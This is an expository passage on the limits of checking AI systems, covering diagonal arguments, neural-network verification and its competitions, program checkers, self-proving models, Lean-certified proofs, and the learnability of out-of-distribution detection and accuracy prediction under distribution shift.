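Bastounis and colleagues claim that the paradox applies to any artificial general intelligence. They argue that such a system must pass every version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by asking written questions. It cannot refuse long questions, because people can answer some questions however long they are. For example, a person with a scrollbar can find the last digit of 000...01 regardless of the number of zeros. The system must therefore accept the long questions that the diagonal argument produces.

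But the person in this example skips almost all of the text. A question that the system fails on contains a large program whose behaviour depends on every line, and nobody could answer it by scrolling to the end. A person would say "I don't know", and a machine that imitates people could do the same. Bastounis and colleagues say that people deal with the paradox this way. The theorem is about systems that always answer, and neither general intelligence nor the Turing test requires a system to always answer.

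The failing questions may also be very long. The bound on their length counts everything needed to store the system, which for a language model with 100 billion two-byte parameters is 200 gigabytes. Bastounis and colleagues reply that a question needs to contain only the code that handles basic arithmetic, usually a tiny part of the whole. That is a good reply for a system with a separate arithmetic program, but a language model that does arithmetic itself has no such part that is easy to copy out. They also expect systems to fail on much shorter questions, but the theorem does not establish this.

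Researchers tried dosage problems on older versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each chatbot solved one problem, got another wrong, and failed to judge whether a different suggested answer was correct. These chatbots' code is not public, so the questions cannot have been the ones that the proof constructs. The chatbots' mistakes were ordinary ones that a better model might avoid.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem depends on numbers being given as programs. The question about Lisa and John gives two whole numbers, and rewording it does not create this difficulty. If the dosage question gives its rates as fractions or finite decimals, a short program can solve every case. The paradox therefore does not show that a system that can handle ordinary rephrasing must make mistakes.

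Even with rates given as programs, the mistakes can be harmless. Suppose the system answers at step 20 and chooses the slower treatment. The two rates then differ by about one part in a trillion, so the treatment takes less than a trillionth of a second longer than necessary. This is still a failure under the formal theorem, where error is the distance between the recommended plan and the best plan, and "0.4 seconds of the first" is far from "0.4 seconds of the second". If near-best plans were acceptable, a program could approximate both rates closely and choose the treatment that appeared faster. It would always finish, and its treatment time could be as close to the shortest possible as anyone wanted. Near-ties do matter in some tasks, such as naming the winner of a race, where a tiny margin decides the right answer.

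Part II is also a worst-case result, so it does not show that failing questions are common. Each failing question is aimed at one system, and another system can often answer it by examining more digits than the first had time to. If the first system answers after a billion steps, the two rates agree to about 600 million decimal places, so the second system would need a great deal of computation to find the difference. There would be little reason to do that computation unless someone had written the question to make the first system fail.

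## Do these theorems bind a finite neural network, and what can still be checked?

The diagonal arguments about halting and about dosage questions concern programs that may run for any length of time or receive questions of any length. A trained image classifier, however, always finishes, because it combines the pixel values with fixed numbers, called weights, in the same sequence of calculations for every image. If it accepts images of only one size, and each pixel has a fixed number of possible values, it has finitely many inputs. A program could then answer any precise question about the classifier by trying every input, so Rice's theorem does not rule this out, as with Majumdar's agents on a fixed budget.

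The obstacle to checking a network on every input is the number of inputs. Suppose a network reads black-and-white pictures, and a computer can run it a billion times a second. A grid of 5 by 5 pixels allows 2²⁵ pictures, about 34 million, and the computer can try them all in about a thirtieth of a second. A grid of 10 by 10 allows 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, which would take about 40 trillion years. A chest X-ray has millions of pixels in many shades of grey, so the number of possible images is far larger still.

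### Why cleverer methods can also be slow

A method that studies the weights might not need to try every input. Many networks consist of layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for such networks, deciding whether any input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities leads to an output that satisfies another is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed input by running the network, but finding one is as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No method can do this quickly in every case unless P = NP, which few researchers expect.

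The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of *n* conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the task is to make all of them true together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute

1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + (1 − *c*))),

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. The network adds up the results for all *n* conditions, so it can output *n* only if the puzzle has a solution.

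This works if every input is exactly 0 or 1, but a network also accepts fractions. Katz and colleagues add units meant to exclude fractions, but their printed formula allows 0.5. A simple fix is to require in the question that *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) be zero for every input, because for *x* between 0 and 1 this quantity is zero only at 0 and 1.

NP-completeness concerns worst-case computing time, and the networks that engineers train may be much easier to check than networks built to encode logic puzzles. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Once we know which ReLUs are passing on a total and which are outputting 0, the whole network is linear and the property is easy to check, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Their program considers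 the two cases for a ReLU separately only when it has to. It proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

### Transformers

Language models are transformers, networks that read a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and weigh the tokens against one another. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that accept or reject a text, as a spam filter does, and ask whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. Many practical questions have this form, such as whether a filter ever lets through a message that contains certain keywords. The answer depends on how the transformer is idealised.

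| Assumptions | Can one program always find the answer? |
|---|---|
| Texts of any length, with exact numbers or with precision that grows slowly with length | No |
| Texts up to a set length | Yes, but the problem is at least NP-complete |
| Texts of any length, with a fixed number of bits for each number | Yes, but it can take exponential time or worse |

The undecidability proof builds a transformer that accepts a text only if the text describes a valid arrangement of tiles. No program can decide for every set of tiles whether such an arrangement exists. A transformer with a fixed number of bits eventually runs out of distinct labels for the positions in a text, so the labels repeat. This has much the same effect as a limit on length.

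In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) find that, for transformers with fixed precision, both this problem and deciding whether two transformers always give the same output can require an exponential amount of memory. The result does not depend on an unproved assumption like P ≠ NP. It holds because a small transformer can describe a pattern that would take an enormous description in simpler formalisms.

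Commercial language models have a maximum text length and store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so questions about a single run of the model are decidable. But a method that works for every transformer would need an impractical amount of computation to answer most of them.

### When a model becomes a general computer

A language model that reads back its own intermediate text can use that text as memory, and an agent can also save files and run code. Theorists ask whether such systems are Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory could. If a class of systems is Turing-complete, the halting problem and Rice's theorem apply to it in full.

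Several proofs that transformers are Turing-complete depend on strong assumptions. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that many such proofs construct a different transformer for each maximum input length. Others let the transformer's numerical precision increase with the length of the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers widely regard unlimited precision as unrealistic, and that a transformer with fixed precision cannot spread its attention evenly over ever longer texts.

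Qiao and colleagues prove that a single transformer of a common design, with fixed precision, is not Turing-complete even with unlimited intermediate text. It cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, because its position labels repeat and the weight it gives to a single token can become so small that it rounds to zero. Even with unlimited precision, the effect of changing one token in a text of length *n* shrinks almost as fast as 1/*n*, so the right next token's lead over a wrong one cannot stay above a fixed margin. These results depend on the design, and Qiao and colleagues cite work showing that transformers of constant size are Turing-complete under different assumptions.

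This limit does not apply to agents. For any program, Qiao and colleagues construct an agent that computes the same results by running fixed-precision transformers in a loop with an external memory and simple tools. The agent has unlimited memory, may take any number of steps, and never miscopies a symbol. The proof specifies the transformers' weights, and nothing guarantees that training would find them.

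An agent with a finite disk is a finite machine, but no checker could make use of that finiteness, because even one megabyte of memory can be in 2^(8,000,000) different states. Programmers treat laptops as general computers for the same reason. For an agent with a deadline, the time-bounded version of the halting result is a better guide. Unlike a classifier that processes one image and stops, an agent that can run code might also encounter or write a program built to contradict it.

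### What network verifiers can prove

Programs called network verifiers can now prove properties of many small and medium-sized networks. A common approach is to track the range of possible values through the network. For example, we might want to prove that a tiny network that outputs max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), the distance of *x* from zero, never outputs more than 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each term can be as large as 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove this. If the verifier splits the range at zero, one term is zero in each half and the limit drops to 1, which completes the proof. Larger networks may need a great many splits.

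Since 2020, research groups have compared their verification tools in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each task consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The tool must prove that every allowed input meets the condition, produce an input that violates it, or give up. A correct result scores 10 points, an incorrect one −150 and giving up 0 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A guess therefore has a higher expected score than giving up only if it is more than 93.75% likely to be right, a probability called the confidence threshold.

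Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools competed on 30 sets of tasks, up from seven tools and 25 sets in 2025. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), proving the condition in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that looks for violations and calculates ranges without any splitting settled 1,551. The ACAS Xu tasks, which originally took from seconds to days, had a time limit of 116 seconds each.

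These are some of the networks in the 2026 competition:

| Network | Number of weights | Condition to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's numerical representation gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is suitable for a whole range of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
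| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same under small changes to between one pixel and all of them |

A language model with 100 billion weights is about 700 times larger than VGG16, for which the competition had only 18 tasks. The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The 94% is also not an estimate for networks in general, because the competing teams vote on which sets of tasks to include, and some proposers remove easy tasks.

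Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but they may lose accuracy. One classifier in the competition labels 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the tool α,β-CROWN proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would make the classifier mislabel the image. It reached no verdict within 1,000 seconds for another 6.6%.

The verifiers themselves contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong or unsupported results for eight of the 13 tools, ranging from one for the winner to 955 for an unfinished entry. The organisers can test a claimed violation by running the network, but they have no equally simple way to test a claimed proof. Two sets of tasks therefore use cases with known answers, and one of these sets turns logic puzzles into networks, as in the NP-completeness proof. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate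 program can check.

That would also make it less important who or what wrote the verifier. The AI programming tool Claude Code wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months under the direction of two researchers. Vibecheck settled 3,108 tasks with no recorded errors.

Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the network rounds at every step, so a proof about a borderline case may not hold for the program that runs.

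### Is competence a property that a verifier can check?

A verifier can only check a condition stated mathematically, such as "the advice is 'clear of conflict' if the other aircraft is more than a certain distance away." It can't check that a model reports a fracture whenever the scan shows one, because that would require a formula for which grids of pixels show a fracture. Nobody has such a formula, and a hospital that did could use it instead of the model.

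Verifiers usually check robustness instead of correctness. Robustness requires the model's label to stay the same when the image changes slightly, which a verifier can check without a description of what a fracture looks like. But if the model misses a fracture on the original scan, a robustness proof shows only that it also misses the fracture on every nearly identical scan. Checking the original answer requires the correct label, which a person can supply for a test image but which doesn't come with a new patient's scan.

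The proof for the sentence classifier in the table leaves a different gap. A large language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network classifies. To create the tasks, researchers generated rewordings of a sentence and took the smallest box containing all their representations. The verifier proves a property of every point in the box. It does not examine the large model, and a rewording the researchers did not generate may lie outside the box.

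Another approach comes closer to verifying competence by using a generator network to define the inputs. In one set of tasks, the generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate is close to the chosen distance for every scene the generator can draw within a given range. Passing this check shows that the second network estimates distance accurately on those scenes, but the result covers real roads only to the extent that the generator draws them faithfully. A similar dependence arises when a network steers a vehicle and so affects its own next input. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition for such systems, in which the proof relies on a mathematical model of how the vehicle moves.

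A verifier can therefore prove that a network meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range. A list of such conditions may cover much of what people mean by competence in a few tasks, such as collision avoidance, but it leaves out the main requirement for reading X-rays.

### Checking one answer instead of the whole system

Users often need to know only whether the answer they just received is correct. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checkers for this purpose. A checker receives a program, an input and the program's output. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker must accept. If the output is wrong for this input, the checker must very probably reject, however the program behaves on other inputs. If the output is right but the program has errors on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject.

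A checker that solved the problem again might repeat the program's mistakes, and it would make the program unnecessary. Blum and Kannan therefore required checking to be faster than solving. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) similarly requires checking to take less computation than any known method of finding the answer.

The standard example is a method by Rūsiņš Freivalds for checking the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices. A program claims that *A* times *B* is *C*. The checker picks a column *r* of random 0s and 1s, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. Suppose the program makes one mistake, writing 51 where the correct entry is 50:

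*A* = (1 2; 3 4), *B* = (5 6; 7 8), claimed *C* = (19 22; 43 51),

where a semicolon separates the two rows. If *r* is (0, 1), then *Br* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50), but *Cr* is (22, 51), so the checker rejects. If *r* is (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the mistake goes unnoticed. Of the four possible columns, two reveal the mistake.

If *C* is not the product *AB*, at least half of the possible columns *x* of 0s and 1s reveal the error by making *A*(*Bx*) differ from *Cx*. This is because *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry, say in column *j*. With the other digits of *x* fixed, switching the *j*th digit between 0 and 1 changes (*AB* − *C*)*x* in that entry's row, so *A*(*Bx*) and *Cx* can agree there for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes 20 independent rounds with a probability of less than one in a million, even if somebody designed it to fool the checker.

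Each round needs about 3*n*² multiplications. For *n* = 10,000, twenty rounds take about 6 billion, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a trillion. For decades nobody knew whether a better method could compute the product in little more than *n*² steps. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For large enough matrices, checking a product therefore provably takes fewer steps than computing one.

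Some checkers also question the program about other inputs. Suppose a program claims that two graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, have different structures. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the program whether the result has the same structure as the first graph. If the claim is true, a correct program's answer always reveals which graph the checker picked. If the claim is false, the shuffled graph could equally have come from either one, so the program's answer matches the checker's choice only half the time. The probability that a false claim passes 20 rounds is again about one in a million.

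Attaching such a checker to an unreliable program, and outputting "I don't know" whenever the checker rejects, produces a system that almost never gives a wrong answer. Bastounis and colleagues' theorem about checkers does not apply here, because the matrix is given as numbers the checker can read rather than as programs that print approximations.

### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2025), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum apply this idea to learned models. They train a model to give an answer and then prove to a verifier that the answer is right. For example, a model might answer that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and add that 53 = 1 × 212 − 1 × 159. The verifier confirms that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. The equation implies that any common divisor of 212 and 159 also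 divides 53, so none can be larger than 53.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the approach sets separate requirements for the verifier and the model. The verifier must reject a wrong answer to any question with high probability, whatever system defends it. The model only has to succeed on average over some source of questions. If training goes badly or the questions change, the model will more often fail to convince the verifier, but the verifier will be no more likely to accept a wrong answer. The user therefore has a guarantee for each accepted answer that doesn't depend on any guarantee about the model.

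*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the ability to find correct answers from the ability to give checkable proofs, since a model may get some problems wrong and still prove its answers to other problems. It proposes keeping one model as the solver and training a second model to put the solver's answers into a form that a verifier can check. The second model must not change the answer.

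The guarantee depends on the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on a hand-designed verifier, and it explores using trained networks as verifiers. A trained verifier could handle more kinds of question, but the evidence that it rejects wrong answers would come mostly from testing. It might also be as unreliable on unusual questions as the model it checks.

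### Proofs that a computer has checked

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that can check proofs on a very wide range of mathematical questions. It accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules, whether the proof comes from a person, a language model or a random search.

In November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the 2008 Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. It concerns polynomials in a string of 0s and 1s whose values lie between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the average, over all strings, of the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips. The conjecture says that if the polynomial has degree *d* and variance *v*, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, however long the string is. This implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with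 exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a system running an unreleased Anthropic model found a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He gives two reasons for believing it, neither of which requires trusting the model: the Lean certificate, and human experts having gone through the proof and understood it. Two mathematicians had withdrawn an earlier proof after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step (Aaronson, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*), the kind of error Lean is designed to catch.

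A certificate doesn't depend on how well the proof is written, and can even come before any human understanding. When OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, it had a Lean certificate, but apparently nobody outside the company had understood it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI's help to read it.

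Pairing a model with Lean produces the kind of error-free system described earlier, which searches for a set time and then gives up. The model may make thousands of failed attempts, but users see only the proofs Lean accepts. This does not require Lean to prove its own soundness, which Gödel's and Löb's theorems would prevent. Users trust Lean's rules and code on other grounds, and they can check the same proof with a second, independently written program. As with the dosage problem, a failed search does not show that no proof exists.

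A certificate also doesn't show that the formal statement means what people intended. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture requires one fixed power of *v*/*d* that works for every polynomial. A version that accidentally let the power depend on the polynomial would be nearly trivial, because any polynomial that varies at all has a bit with some influence, and a high enough power of *v*/*d* is smaller than that influence. Lean would accept a short proof of that version, so somebody has to read the statement and its definitions, though not the whole proof. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version of PSI's proof.

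Aaronson is impatient with critics who focus on minor discrepancies between the Lean proofs and the human-readable versions. He is right if the versions differ only in the argument, since the formal argument is sufficient by itself. A difference between the theorem statements would be serious, because Lean might then have verified a different theorem.

The same risk arises with software. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, and a proof assistant would certify it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items in the input.

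Many tasks have no formal specification, such as judging whether a summary is fair, whether advice suits the person who asked for it, or whether a shadow on a scan is a broken rib. For the rib, the closest substitutes for a verifier are a second radiologist, who may make the same mistake, and a follow-up scan, which may come too late to help the patient.

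## Can a model detect inputs unlike those it was trained on?

When nobody can verify a model's answers, a hospital might still try to detect scans that differ from the training data and send them to a radiologist. But a system also has to learn to detect these out-of-distribution inputs, which is harder than ordinary learning because the training data contain no examples of them.

### Learning from one source only

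Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, give the standard formal version of this problem. The learner receives *n* labelled examples from a familiar source. Each later input comes from the familiar source with probability 1 − α and from an unknown source with probability α. The learner must give familiar inputs their usual labels and mark the others as unfamiliar, without knowing α or having seen examples from the unknown source.

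Whether detection is learnable depends on the set of possible pairs of sources and the class of possible detectors. It is learnable if a single algorithm works for every pair in the set, meaning that its expected error is within ε(*n*) of the error of the best detector in the class for that pair, where ε(*n*) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The algorithm need not be perfect, since even the best detector in the class may make errors.

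Suppose each input is a single number. Familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and unfamiliar ones evenly between 8 and 18. A fifth of each kind lie between 8 and 10, where nothing distinguishes them. If the two kinds are equally common, every detector gets half of the inputs in this range wrong, which is 10% of all inputs. More data or computing power cannot reduce this error.

The definition only asks the learner to match the best detector, so an unavoidable error does not by itself make detection unlearnable. The difficulty is that the best detector depends on α:

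| Share of unfamiliar inputs (α) | Error if everything above 8 is flagged | Error if everything above 10 is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 2% | 18% |

The training data look the same in all three rows, so the learner has no way to choose.

Fang and colleagues turn this observation into a necessary condition. Let R_in be a detector's error rate on familiar inputs and R_out its error rate on unfamiliar ones. For every α, the lowest achievable value of (1 − α)R_in + αR_out must equal (1 − α) times the lowest R_in plus α times the lowest R_out. This means a single detector must be able to do about as well on both sources as specialised detectors do on each. The condition is necessary because the learner's output cannot depend on α, so it has to be nearly optimal both when α is 0 and when α is close to 1. In the example, a detector that never flags anything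 has R_in = 0, and one that always flags has R_out = 0. The specialised detectors therefore have a combined error of zero, but the best single detector has an error of 10% at α = 50%.

So if the two sources can be any pair, detection is not learnable for any class containing two detectors that flag different inputs. Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for AUROC.

They then consider only sources that do not overlap. Their result uses the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, the largest number of inputs that the class can split into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that enough examples will lead to a nearly optimal classifier, but detection is not learnable if the class has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and contains detectors that accept unlimited numbers of inputs. For detectors built from fully connected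 neural networks, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of one size meet this condition, so a learner could accept exactly the images it has seen and flag all others, but it would need to see nearly every familiar image that is likely to occur.

Detection can sometimes be learned. If there are only finitely many possible familiar sources, it is learnable exactly when each one has a detector that performs close to the best both on that source and on every unfamiliar source that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues expect this condition to hold when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in subject and style, and they advise against hoping for one detector that works everywhere.

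### Failure without overlap

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow any detector and relax the definition of learning. Uniform learnability requires one fixed number of examples to be enough for every pair of sources. Non-uniform learnability lets the learner draw more examples for difficult sources, provided that it eventually stops. They prove that detection is not even non-uniformly learnable if the only assumption is that the sources do not overlap.

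Detection can fail because infinitely many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar sources fit any finite set of examples. Suppose the familiar source draws from a billion points scattered at random between 0 and 1, and the unfamiliar source draws from a different billion points scattered in the same way. After 1,000 examples, a learner that accepts only the points it has seen will flag nearly every familiar input, while a learner that accepts the whole interval will miss every unfamiliar one. More examples would eventually help, but the learner can't detect that it needs them, because a source that covered the whole interval would produce examples that look the same. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no method can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair, where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. When half of the inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 25%.

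Detection becomes possible if the learner knows something about how the sources are separated, for example that every familiar input is more than some distance τ from every unfamiliar one. It can then accept everything within τ of a training example and will never accept an unfamiliar input. If τ is 1 and the familiar inputs lie between 0 and 100, that range can be divided into 100 segments of length 1. One example in a segment is enough for the detector to accept the whole segment. After 10,000 examples, the segments with no example contain less than 0.4% of familiar inputs on average, whatever the source. But if each input consists of ten such measurements, the same argument requires at least 100¹⁰ cells, and a scan has millions of pixels.

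Garov and Chaudhuri's main results are as follows.

| What the learner knows, besides the lack of overlap | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| The sources are at least a known distance apart | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The probability density of one source changes smoothly, to a known degree | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
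| The familiar region is convex (in two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| The familiar region is convex and the source has a probability density | Yes | No |

A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the learner can safely accept any input inside the polygon that joins its examples. This method fails when almost all familiar inputs lie on the rim of a disc. The polygon touches the rim only at its corners, so the detector flags nearly every new familiar input as unfamiliar.

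*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the familiar region belongs to a known class of shapes and everything outside it is unfamiliar. If the region is an interval, the learner can accept everything between its smallest and largest examples. After 999 examples, only about 0.2% of familiar inputs fall outside that range on average. The general method is to accept an input only if it lies in every shape in the class that contains all the examples. If the shapes are half-planes, the accepted region is again the polygon that joins the examples, so the method fails on the same example as before, a source on the rim of a disc, although half-planes have a VC dimension of only 3. An older theorem shows that the method works if and only if the shapes formed by intersecting members of the class also have a finite VC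 dimension.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a gap between the sources. That is plausible, but a hospital can't confirm from its own scans that there will be a gap between them and scans from the next unfamiliar source.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not identify which of a model's answers are wrong. Suppose the X-ray model reads 900 ordinary scans with a 12% error rate and 100 scans from a new machine with a 15% error rate. Flagging all 100 unfamiliar scans avoids 15 errors but discards 85 correct readings, and the 108 errors on ordinary scans remain.

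Most detectors reuse a classifier trained only on familiar data. Some flag an input if the classifier is unsure of its label, and others if the classifier's internal representation of the input, its "features", is far from those of the training examples. Li and colleagues found that both methods can fail badly. They trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A feature-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs. Uncertainty-based detectors, tested on 14 models with cutoffs that accepted 95% of familiar images, also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. Detectors often mistook familiar images for unfamiliar ones too, and separated ordinary photographs with several valid labels from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

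Larger models detect unfamiliar inputs better, but detection improves slowly with size. Li and colleagues trained a detector on the features of the largest model they tested, which had learned from internet-scale image data. The detector was given examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, although a real detector would not have examples of the unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC on a difficult benchmark was still below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

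Another approach is to model how common each input is in the familiar source and flag the rare ones. Li and colleagues show that a better model of the familiar source can be a worse detector. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar source rates numbers as more suspicious the further they are from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, which always rates lower numbers as more typical, reaches 0.92 because the unfamiliar inputs tend to be higher. But someone would need to know where the unfamiliar inputs lie to know to choose the wrong model.

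Failing to detect an unfamiliar input may also do no harm. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a different dataset for the same task, uncertainty-based detectors classified more than 95% of the examples as familiar. But both datasets use the same three answers, so the model may still judge many of the SNLI examples correctly.

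Training a model to detect unfamiliar inputs can reduce its competence. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to give uncertain predictions on a collection of strange images, it became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar image, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. A hospital that needs its model to work with a new scanner would have little use for one trained to give uncertain predictions on every image from that scanner.

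### Predicting accuracy on a new source

A hospital might instead ask how accurate the model will be at a new site, where it has many scans but no diagnoses. This problem is closely related to domain adaptation, in which a learner uses labelled examples from one source and unlabelled examples from another to predict the second source's labels.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the difficulty with evenly spaced points on a line. The training source produces only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new source produces only the even-numbered points. The two sources look much alike, because any interval contains nearly the same share of each. The even-numbered points might all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1. The learner sees identical data either way, and any prediction that is right in one case is wrong in the other,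 so its expected error rate is at least 50% in at least one case.

Every point keeps its label in this example. Researchers often assume a fixed labelling rule, which they call "covariate shift", but the example shows that this assumption is weaker than it looks. Ben-David and colleagues compare it with two others: that the unlabelled inputs from the two sources are similar, as measured using the class of classifiers in use, and that some single classifier in the class has a low error on both sources. These two together are enough for successful adaptation, but either one combined with a fixed labelling rule is not.

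Whether such a classifier exists is hard to check. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, states a standard bound:

error on the new source ≤ error on the training source + *D* + λ.

Here *D* measures how much more the model disagrees with other classifiers in the class on the new inputs than on the old ones, and unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. λ is the lowest total error that any single classifier in the class achieves over the two sources. It cannot in general be estimated without labels from the new source. Stavropoulos introduces a training objective that removes the training error from the bound, apart from a small constant, but λ remains.

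A hospital that only wants to measure an existing model's accuracy faces the same obstacle. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlabelled data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new source only if the assumptions about the change also determine the probability of each label for each input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could construct the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the task.

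Suppose half of the patients at the first hospital are ill, and scans are cloudy for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. A model that diagnoses illness whenever a scan is cloudy is right 80% of the time. At a second hospital, only 36% of scans are cloudy.

- If a cloudy scan still means what it did before, 75% of patients with cloudy scans are ill and 87.5% of those with clear scans are healthy. The model's accuracy is then 83%.
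- If the illness affects scans as before but is rarer, only 10% of patients can be ill. The model is then right about 90% of them and 70% of the rest, so its accuracy is 72%.

The unlabelled scans are the same in both cases, and a method that gives the right estimate for one gives the wrong estimate for the other.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a practical method. If a model is right on 88% of familiar test cases, they find the confidence level that 88% of those cases exceed. If only 80% of the new cases exceed that level, they predict 80% accuracy on the new cases. Across image and text benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They stress that the method must fail for some kinds of change, and the unlabelled data alone are not enough to determine whether the move to a new hospital is one of them.

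### Abstaining where the training data leave the answer open

A system that may abstain can have a guarantee for any new source, as Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond Perturbations*. They assume that the labelling rule stays fixed and belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. They also give the learner unlabelled inputs from the new source. Their method, Rejectron, works as follows:

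1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs that the system still answers.
3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two disagree and repeat step 2. If not, stop.

The true labelling rule is in the class and agrees with the first classifier on the training examples. If the first classifier were wrong on many of the inputs the system still answers, the true rule would be a suitable second classifier, so the search would not have stopped.

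This method does not need to detect unfamiliar inputs, because it abstains only when the training data do not determine the answer. Suppose a body temperature is normal if it lies between two unknown limits, and the training data include normal readings of 36.2 and 37.1. The system can safely call 36.7 normal even if no training example was close to it.

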